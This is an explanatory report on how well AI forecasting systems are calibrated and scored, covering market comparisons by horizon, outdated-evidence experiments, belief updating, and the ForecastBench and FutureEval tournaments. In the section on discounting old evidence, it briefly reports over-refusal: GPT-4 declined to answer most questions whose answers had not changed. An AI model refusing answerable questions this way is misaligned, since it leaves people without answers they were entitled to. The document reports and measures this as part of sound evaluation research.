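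The models' skill could fall near the outcome without their forecasts getting worse, because skill depends on the ratio of a model's error to the market's, and the market was improving. Suppose the market's Brier score falls from 0.180 to 0.050 over its life, while a model's falls from 0.150 to 0.092. The model's skill drops from +0.17 to −0.84, even though its forecasts have become much more accurate. The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors when the market price is close to 0 or 1. If a contract trades at 3 cents and the event doesn't happen, a model that gave it a 10% chance has a squared error 11 times the market's, though both errors are tiny. Claude's skill was −0.692 on markets priced more than 40 points from 50%, and +0.301 on those within 10 points of it. Prices tend to move towards 0 or 1 near the end, which probably explains part of the drop.

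The figures also don't measure calibration, because a model could be well calibrated at every checkpoint and still fall behind a market that had become better at separating events that happen from those that don't. The time left at each checkpoint also varies, because the markets lasted from 2 to 337 days. The halfway point was one day before closing in the shortest market and about 24 weeks before closing in the longest.

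The advantage at opening may be partly an artefact. Lee and colleagues used only markets that settled after October 2025, the latest stated knowledge cutoff among the models. This should keep the outcomes out of the training data, but the data could still include news from after a market opened. A market that lasted 337 days and closed by January 2026 must have opened by the end of February 2025. A model trained on data from later that year could have drawn on months of news that the first traders had not seen. Date-filtered search can also leak later news.

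Search made the most difference just before closing, when it raised every model's skill by at least 0.73. At opening, its effect ranged from −0.08 to +0.21. At the last checkpoint, a model without search was compared with a price that reflected the latest news.

Lee and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive and give no confidence intervals for them. Each checkpoint has only 150 markets, and a model's five forecasts for a market share an outcome. The decline from opening to closing appears in all ten models, which makes it more credible than the exact figures, but the models were all tested on the same markets.

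### Overconfidence at 7, 30 and 60 days

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring calibration by horizon in *LEAP* (Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting). They compared two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the baseline, a model reads all the evidence at once and gives its probabilities. In LEAP, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines these judgments with a prior, a base rate set before the model sees the evidence. On one type of question, for example, the formula treats a strongly supporting article as about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as likely to appear if an answer is right as if it is wrong. At full weight, one such article would raise a 20% prior to 59%.

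The overconfidence measure groups forecasts by the probability given to the favored answer. It averages how far that probability exceeds the share of right answers in each group, counting groups with no excess as zero. On 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, overconfidence was 0.317 for the baseline and 0.150 for LEAP. The ECE was 0.184 for the baseline and 0.088 for LEAP.

These numbers don't exactly fit the description. If both measures weighted the groups by size, overconfidence could never exceed the ECE, because the ECE includes the same excesses plus any shortfalls. The overconfidence measure must use different weights or a different definition, so 0.317 doesn't necessarily mean "32 points too confident".

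LEAP's advantage over the baseline on this measure grew from 13.3 points at 7 days to 23.3 points at 60 days. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the baseline continuing to favor one answer strongly when the evidence is weak, while LEAP becomes more cautious. This is plausible, but the figures are differences between two methods, so a larger advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the baseline is more overconfident at longer range. The advantage would grow by the same amount if the baseline's overconfidence stayed at 30 points while LEAP's fell from 16.7 to 6.7.

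There are two other reasons for caution. Dividing 60 tasks among three horizons leaves few in each. Chen and colleagues also drew the 60 from a benchmark of 347 tasks, more than half of which are converted search puzzles, such as identifying a cathedral from clues about its history. These puzzles have a cutoff date for searches but no future event to wait for, so a 60-day horizon means little for them.

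The most useful result for long-range forecasting may be that removing the prior raised LEAP's ECE from 0.088 to 0.213, worse than the baseline's. A base rate probably matters more as the horizon lengthens and evidence about the particular case becomes less informative, though Chen and colleagues did not break this result down by horizon.

### Market prices far from expiry

Prices in prediction markets, which have a much longer history than AI forecasters, are less well calibrated further from the outcome. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, analysed 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, all lasting about a month or more. Contracts priced at 20 cents on the dollar paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, and this bias was stronger more than 100 days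 before expiry than in the last 100 days.

Page and Clemen explain this by traders' preference for having money sooner. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and pays $1 in a year, and traders want a 10% return for waiting. A buyer must think the event has at least an 88% chance of happening, since 0.80 × 1.1 = 0.88. Someone betting against the event puts up only 20 cents, and must think it has at least a 22% chance of not happening, or at most a 78% chance of happening. Traders who put the chance between 78% and 88% stay out. The price is closer to 78 cents than to 88, so waiting discourages more potential buyers than sellers, and the price falls towards 50 cents. When the price is below 50 cents, the same process pushes it up.

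The explanation is incomplete, because some traders paid more than 91 cents for a year-long contract, which nobody would do if all traders wanted a 10% return. Exploiting the bias by buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the markets. But a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing, which may be why the bias persisted.

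AI systems have no money tied up in their forecasts, so this cause doesn't apply to them, and long-range market prices are not evidence that they will be too cautious. But the bias makes the market easier to beat at long range. On political markets, contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 92.8% of the time. Someone who saw that price and forecast 93% would have had a skill of about 20% relative to the market on those contracts, without knowing anything about the events. Le found the same compression in political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, so it is not unique to Intrade. An AI system that beats an early price may be better informed than the traders, or it may only be avoiding their bias.

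### Human forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Human experts made the forecasts with the longest horizons in this evidence. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 after the last deadlines passed in 2022. The 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second round also included 40 questions on border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the full list of questions after the deadlines, so questions that settled early did not bias the results.

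Calibration was good overall. The miscalibration term in the Brier score was 0.002 for specialists in nuclear proliferation and 0.003 for others, equivalent to typical gaps of about 4 and 5 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For border changes, it was 0.002 for both groups. But these figures combine all three horizons, so errors at different horizons could cancel out. Forecasts of border changes were too low on average at every horizon, though the shortfall was statistically significant only at five years. Forecasts of proliferation were too high.

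The answer scale also made good calibration easier. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of their answers, and most of those were close to the truth because most of the events were unlikely. Forecasts above 50% are a harder test. On proliferation, 77% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% came true, compared with 55% of the non-specialists'.

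Brier scores rose (worsened) with the forecast horizon by about 0.002 a year on proliferation and 0.005 a year on borders, or 0.04 and 0.10 over the 20 years between the shortest and longest horizons. But a rising Brier score does not necessarily mean declining skill. Only one of the 42 proliferation events had happened within five years, and five had happened within 25. Someone who knew those frequencies and gave them as the forecast for every country would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, an increase of 0.08. The forecasters' score on proliferation rose by only half as much. Much of the apparent decline came from more of the events having time to happen.

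Discrimination depended more on the subject than on the horizon. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same forecasts, gives an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on proliferation over 25 years. On border changes, the AUC was 0.86 even at five years. Expertise helped on proliferation but not on border changes, though both are slow-moving subjects.

The study also tested whether each person's forecasts for different dates were consistent. If the chance of an event is 20% in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% in ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% in 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than this. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the risk to decline. An evaluator can run the same check on an AI system without waiting for any outcomes, though consistent forecasts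 can still all be too high.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Their results are evidence that some 25-year questions are predictable, but not that a forecaster with a good one-year record can be trusted at 25 years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a more direct test now under way, a tournament with forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. Researchers will be able to compare accuracy at different horizons over the coming decades.

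### The longest record for an AI system

No AI system has a usable live record of forecasts more than a year ahead, and the year-ahead record covers only a narrow range of questions. It comes from ForecastBench's dataset questions, whose year-ahead forecasts have been coming due since July 2025. An evaluator would have to score these forecasts separately from the more numerous short-range ones to support a claim about year-ahead calibration.

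That record comes from systems that were forecasting by December 2025. A system released in September 2026 can't have a full set of resolved year-ahead forecasts until September 2027. By December 2026, it can have complete results only for forecasts made up to about three months ahead.

A backtest can cover a longer horizon only by using an older model. For example, a model whose training data ended in late 2023 could forecast events in late 2026, three years ahead, without search. A few months of uncertainty about its knowledge cutoff would matter less than in a short-range test. But the result would apply to a model several generations old, working without the search tools current models normally use.

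## Experiments with outdated evidence

Even a one-week forecast can go wrong if it relies on a fact that stopped being true a year ago. Suppose that in December 2026 a system has to forecast whether a company will sell one of its divisions within six months. It retrieves an article that was accurate in June 2024, when the company's chief executive was determined to sell. The evidence is two and a half years old, even though the system has only just retrieved it.

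A model's training cutoff is only the latest possible date for a fact it learned in training. For example, a model with a cutoff of January 2026 might know who ran a company only from text written in 2024. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, similarly distinguish between the dates of a question-answering model's training data, any documents it consults, and the question.

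### A simple ageing model

Suppose that facts of a given kind change at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that one of them has not changed after t years is e^(−λt). If a system was 95% confident in the fact when the evidence was new, its confidence now should be

0.95 × e^(−λt).

For the chief executive, a 10% yearly rate of change and evidence that is 2.5 years old give a probability of 0.95 × e^(−0.25), or about 0.74. The formula ignores the small chance that the fact changed and then changed back.

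| Rate of change | Confidence after 6 months | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10% a year | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% a year | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The effect on the forecast depends on how much the fact matters. Say the system would give the sale a 90% chance if the same person is still in charge and a 30% chance otherwise. If it ignores the article's age, its forecast is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. If it allows for the article's age, its forecast is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.3, or 74%. If a successor would be more eager to sell, the same adjustment would raise the forecast.

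Small risks add up when a forecast depends on several old facts. If five independent facts each have a 78% chance of still holding, the chance that all five still hold is 29%.

A constant rate of change is wrong for facts that change on a schedule. The host of the next Summer Olympics normally changes every four years, an average of 25% a year, but it stays the same until the Games end and then is certain to change. Rates can also shift over time. Zhang and Choi give the example of the world's tallest building, which changes more often as technology advances.

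An average rate of change can also mislead when a class mixes stable and unstable facts. If half the facts never change and half change at 20% a year, 57% of them still hold after ten years, whereas a constant rate of 10% predicts 37%. A rate estimated from a history with no changes is useless, because it is zero and implies that the fact will never change. Ten years without a change are compatible with a rate of up to about 30% a year, at the 95% confidence level.

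Zhang and Choi tested this kind of discount on 322 questions, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. They trained one model to predict how long an answer would stay true. They then took a question-answering model trained on the 2018 answers and multiplied its confidence in each answer by the predicted chance that the answer would stay true for three years. This lowered the question-answering model's ECE in 2021 from 0.265 to 0.131.

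Most of that improvement came from lower confidence overall. When Zhang and Choi spread the same total reduction in confidence evenly across all answers, the ECE fell to 0.180. The discount also did not improve discrimination between right and wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.766 before and 0.765 after. It was not precise enough to identify the individual answers that had gone out of date.

A second model in the same study looked up its answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Giving it the 2021 edition raised its accuracy only from 17.1% to 19.6% and lowered its ECE from 0.433 to 0.370. Keeping the 2018 edition but discounting the model's confidence lowered the ECE to 0.235. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones rely much more on the documents they retrieve.

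### Outdated documents that override correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals, cases in which the correct answer has changed, from medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

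Twelve models answered the medical questions without any documents. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% on reversals from long before their training, but only from 61% to 90% on recent ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder.

In the main experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used only questions that a model had already answered correctly on its own. They then gave the model one outdated document, which stated the old recommendation and its year, and asked again. Without being instructed to trust the document, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024, changed 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers, respectively. The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 20–44% and 25–51%, because the samples had only 53 and 51 questions. Outside medicine, the rates were 15–17% for Llama and 29–44% for Qwen.

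When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the medical rates rose to 66% and 75%. Part of that increase comes from the models following the instruction. Larger models did no better under this instruction, with rates of 91% for Llama-3.1-70B and 85% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction, but only 12 of 46 in law.

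These models had no general difficulty with documents and followed both old and new ones. When six open models received an up-to-date document instead of an outdated one, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions.

In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates to tell if a recommendation is out of date. They took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation expired. For each reversal, models saw the same old document twice, with an evaluation date before the expiry and then one after it, and chose between the old and new answers each time. The table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell when the date moved past the expiry, from 0 for a model that ignored the date to 100 for one that always switched.

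| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Stating the expiry nearly removed the error in the two large models. The errors with dates alone may be partly due to missing knowledge, since the experiment included reversals that the models may not have known about, and a reader cannot deduce an unknown reversal from the dates of the document and the question. Once the expiry was stated, the models only had to compare two dates. Still, the low scores with dates alone suggest that the models did little to discount old documents for their age.

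Asking a model whether a document is out of date does not solve the problem either. Qwen2.5-7B rated 76 of the 87 outdated medical documents "uncertain" and only one "superseded". Llama-3.1-8B rated all 87 "superseded", but it also gave that rating to 39 of the 87 current documents. When the prompt told Llama to follow the document, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrong, even though it had rated the documents "superseded" and could otherwise answer those questions correctly.

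### Why an outdated answer can look confident

A model can be confident because it is out of date. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so the training text overwhelmingly gave his name. Newer text would also have named his successor, Josh Shapiro, which might have made the model less confident. Common measures of a model's uncertainty reflect how strongly it favors one answer over others and do not account for how long ago the answer was true.

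In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned a company, such as who coached a football team in a given year. They used dated records to label a fact as changed if its answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026, then tested whether various signals could separate changed facts from unchanged ones.

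Checks based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. One check is to ask the same question several times and look for disagreement, but a model that has memorised an old name can repeat it every time. When the model named someone who had already left the post before the model's cutoff, 31% of these outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

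A probe of the models' internal states did much better, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.93. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a score from a model's internal states as the model begins its answer. Elbadry and colleagues trained it on some facts and tested it on others. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question would have revealed much of the answer.

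The probe probably picks up signs that a change was likely, since it can't detect a change that came after the cutoff. For example, Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, and Wolf was near the end of his second, so text from 2022 was enough to predict that he would be out of office by 2024.

Part of the probe's success could come from learning which kinds of position change hands often. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues scored each fact with the constant-rate formula, using its recorded changes before the cutoff. On the 92% of questions about facts with a recorded change, the formula reached an AUC of 0.709 without access to the model, better than every uncertainty check, while the probe reached 0.905. On the other 8%, the formula fell to chance, as expected when the estimated rate is zero, and the probe scored 0.777.

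The probe could help a system decide what to look up. In a simulation where the system could check 20% of its answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the constant-rate formula and 45% for a simple uncertainty measure. The 45% is surprisingly high for a measure that had looked nearly useless, so the simulation may have used an easier mix of questions.

The probe is hard to use in forecasting because it needs access to a model's internal states, which the companies behind the strongest models do not give to customers. Elbadry and colleagues also tested it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The probe's score ranks facts, but it may not be a calibrated probability that could go into a forecast.

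### From factual questions to forecasts

The flip rates of 30% and 37% are not estimates of how often outdated evidence spoils a forecast. A factual question has a right answer on the day someone asks it, so an outdated document can make a system's answer wrong, but outdated evidence may shift a forecast's probability only slightly. Forecasting agents also read many documents, and a newer one may correct an older one.

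The underlying weakness probably carries over, because a forecaster has to know the present situation to predict what comes next. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents that relied on an outdated launch window made the same kind of mistake.

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) ran a test closer to forecasting. They generated about 31,500 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and asked models to predict the answers. From the start of the period to the end, average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before its knowledge cutoff and 19% per year after it.

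Retrieval helped when the articles were recent, but performance still declined over time. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its training cutoff than with no articles. Even when given the article that contained the answer, most models did slightly worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that old training also makes a model worse at interpreting new text.

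These results concern accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. Some of the decline is unrelated to forecasting. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two models below 50% on true-or-false questions. Accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021 in every model, including those with much later cutoffs, so the age of the training data can't be the whole explanation.

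### Whether models revise forecasts when news arrives

A system that has found newer evidence still has to change its forecast by the right amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this on 1,613 Metaculus questions and news items, matched in pairs. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one most similar to the comment. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rated the chance of the event from 1 to 10, first without the news item and then with it. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

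The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or both stayed the same, in only 22% to 35% of cases. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. These small models were better at judging which way the news should move a forecast than at expressing that direction through two separate numbers.

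When the two larger reasoning models received every news item so far instead of only the latest, their agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. They also became more likely to change their forecasts when the crowd had not changed its own. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new items equal weight, which would be the same failure to discount old documents that Ahmed and colleagues found.

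The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they were. On a ten-point scale, a model would normally move in steps of 10 percentage points, but any movement by the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and the model stayed at 6 out of 10, the model was marked wrong. The crowd could also react to things that were not in the one selected article.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models changed their forecasts too little, but their figures do not establish this. They report the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which is the same whether the model moved 15 points too little or 15 points too much. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, also points out that Yuan and colleagues did not directly compare the sizes of the changes. They rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that a rise from 60% to 90% counted as only about 13 points, which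 would have made a model that matched the crowd exactly seem to overreact.

Jhang ran a cleaner test on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated the chance that a statement about it was true. It then read one more sentence, which people had labelled as making the statement more or less likely, and estimated again. In all 15 configurations, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the extra sentence began with "Someone said that". A smaller response to hearsay is sensible, but in several configurations this wording also caused more moves in the wrong direction.

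Jhang's test has no standard for how large a change should be, and it covers everyday scenes rather than future events. Still, its results make it unlikely that current models simply ignore new information. Some may even respond too strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models choosing a series of experiments inferred more from each new batch of data than a rational agent would.

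An evaluator can check whether a system underreacts or overreacts to new evidence without waiting for outcomes. A forecaster who is at 60% today and expects to be at 70% tomorrow should already be at 70%, so the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. If a system's high forecasts tend to keep rising and its low ones tend to keep falling, it is underreacting. If its forecasts tend to jump and then fall back, it is overreacting. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a test of this kind to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.

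### Dating, refreshing and discounting the evidence

A system can guard against outdated evidence by recording the date on which the source shows each key fact was true. The dates of the search and of the page's last update are poor substitutes. The most important facts to check are those that would change the forecast most. In the company example, the forecast differs by 60 points depending on who is in charge, so the system should confirm that first.

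The next step is to look for a newer source. Searching for what might have replaced the fact is more useful than searching for the fact itself. For example, a query about the company's new chief executive is more likely to find a successor than a query about the old one. If the system finds that a fact has expired, it should state the expiry date to the model, because the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment handled stated expiry dates well but did poorly with publication dates alone.

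Ranking search results by date has limited benefit. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentioned a replacement. With accurate dates, it cut the flip rate by 5 to 10 points, including from 64% to 54% for one model on legal questions. With missing dates it made little difference, and with wrong dates it never put the current document first. A recent article may also repeat an old fact without checking it. Search in general has mixed effects, as the *TimeSeek* results at market opening showed.

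A search that finds nothing new is also evidence that a fact still holds, if the search was good enough. The article about the chief executive has a 22% chance of being out of date after 2.5 years. Suppose a search would find news of a successor 90% of the time if there were one, but it finds none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a change falls to 0.22 × 0.1 / (0.22 × 0.1 + 0.78), or about 3%, and confidence in the fact rises from 0.74 to 0.92. If the search would find such news half the time, confidence rises only to 0.83.

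A system should rely less on a fact it can't update, but it need not refuse to answer. In 2023, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of Zhang and Choi's questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. A forecaster that declined this often when its evidence was old would be of little use.

The rate of change is usually a guess, so the system should try several rates. With no newer source, the chance of the sale is 80% at a rate of 5% a year and 65% at a rate of 20%. Reporting that range along with the central forecast of 74% shows the reader how much the answer depends on an article from 2024.

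## Live forecasting tournaments

In a live tournament, the organisers publish questions that nobody can answer yet, record each system's probabilities, and score them as the outcomes arrive. This tests the whole forecasting system, including its ability to detect out-of-date articles. Live forecasts are the strongest evidence about an AI forecaster because no outcome can leak into the training data or search results, and the organisers can't choose questions by how they turned out.

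Backtest results have not always replicated. In 2024, a system by Phan and colleagues narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 settled Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, another researcher informally found that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions, and articles that Google had misdated may have leaked the outcomes.

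Live tournaments take months to produce evidence. Metaculus ran its spring 2026 tournament from 7 January to 15 April, and the last events were not settled until May. Wilson (2026) published the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September, almost eight months after the first forecasts. Bot makers could also switch models during the season, so one bot's score may cover several versions.

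### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions on ForecastBench. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December 2025. Karger and colleagues designed the dataset questions to take a separate forecast for each of eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years.

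The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For each question, systems give a single forecast of the final outcome. Systems on the main ("tournament") leaderboard may use any tools, and their prompts include a market price that is usually ten days old.

Because entrants join at different times and answer different questions, raw Brier scores would favor those who got easy ones, so Bastani and colleagues adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If a system forecasts 80%, the price implies 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each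 question's difficulty from how well different forecasters did on it. The two types count equally in the overall score, so the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions carry as much weight as their 521 dataset questions.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted these scores to a "Brier Index", on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Dominus worked out the formula for market questions from the published code:

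index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where a is the adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all settled market questions. For the superforecasters, a is −0.0173. With C at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

The index can change even when the forecasts don't. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported index scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The drop came entirely from C, which rose by 37% because the market did worse on newly settled questions.

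### How FutureEval works

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of tournaments for bots, and in most seasons a team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Questions ranged from how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter to where March 2026 would rank among the warmest on record.

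The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that had been lucky on those questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

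The teams' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the professionals said 80% and the bots said 72%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms.

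### The 2026 results

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Tests of whether each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

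Wilson reports that FutureEval's professional forecasters still narrowly beat the bot team in the summer season, by 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
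| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but the further change in the summer could be noise (p = 0.784). Individual bots have also gained on individual professionals. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

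Humans and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, with a bot called laertes in first. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, though he now works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

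### Why no significant difference is not equality

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate. A test can easily miss a real difference when the data are few or noisy.

In FutureEval's last two seasons, the spring data are better evidence that the bot and professional teams are close, even though the summer p-value was higher (0.935, compared with about 0.49 in the spring on the same two-sided basis). The summer gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer data are therefore compatible with the bots giving the actual outcome about 6% less probability than the professionals, or 6% more. The spring data rule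 out gaps that large in either direction.

Metaculus points out that even the spring result wasn't a tie. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they won. If the two sides were equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The professionals may have had a real advantage on typical questions, with a few large bot wins cancelling it out in the average.

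Showing that two forecasters are practically equal requires a different test. The evaluator decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, say two points, and checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2. Passing this test in the summer season would have required about ten times as many questions, even if the observed difference had been exactly zero.

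ForecastBench has the same problem on market questions. Dominus's adjusted scores are −0.0220 for Cassi's system and −0.0173 for the superforecasters, a difference of 0.0047 in Cassi's favor. Combining the two published intervals as if they were independent gives a range from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues treated an overall gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 as a modest human lead. The data on market questions can't rule out a human lead of that size today.

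The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the intervals overlap substantially and that rankings may shift as more questions settle. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### The age of the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that ForecastBench's human baseline comes from a single round in July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters each forecast once, largely alone and with minimal updating. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams forecast better than individuals, and says that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. The institute itself lists the baseline's age as a caveat and acknowledges that the statistical comparison grows less reliable over time.

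The humans and the recent systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison between them has to be statistical. On dataset questions, the comparison relies on a chain of older systems, some of which answered some of the same questions as the humans, and others some of the same questions as newer systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters themselves had pointed out that each layer of adjustment adds uncertainty.

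The objection is weaker for market questions, where each side is scored against the market price on its own questions. The two sets of questions could still differ in a way that favors one side, since the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Dominus checked this by reweighting the questions, and the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A harder problem is that market prices may have become more or less accurate between 2024, when the humans forecast, and 2026, when the AI systems did. The AI systems would then have had a harder or easier benchmark to beat.

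The superforecasters worked alone, without discussion, but ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, so they still get the benefit of averaging.

FutureEval best addresses the complaint about the baseline because its professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and can discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus's statement that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was true of the four seasons with results published by then, but the spring analysis, published in September, put the professionals' lead at 1.25 points. An outdated baseline therefore can't fully explain the near-parity on ForecastBench, at least for questions that settle within a few months. However, the professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and nobody has tested those superforecasters as a team against current systems on a large set of live questions.

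Good Judgment's other main complaint, about the choice of questions, has no such answer. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can use sports statistics for the first and climate records for the second, as it would for a dataset question. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, so a good ForecastBench score is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast them.

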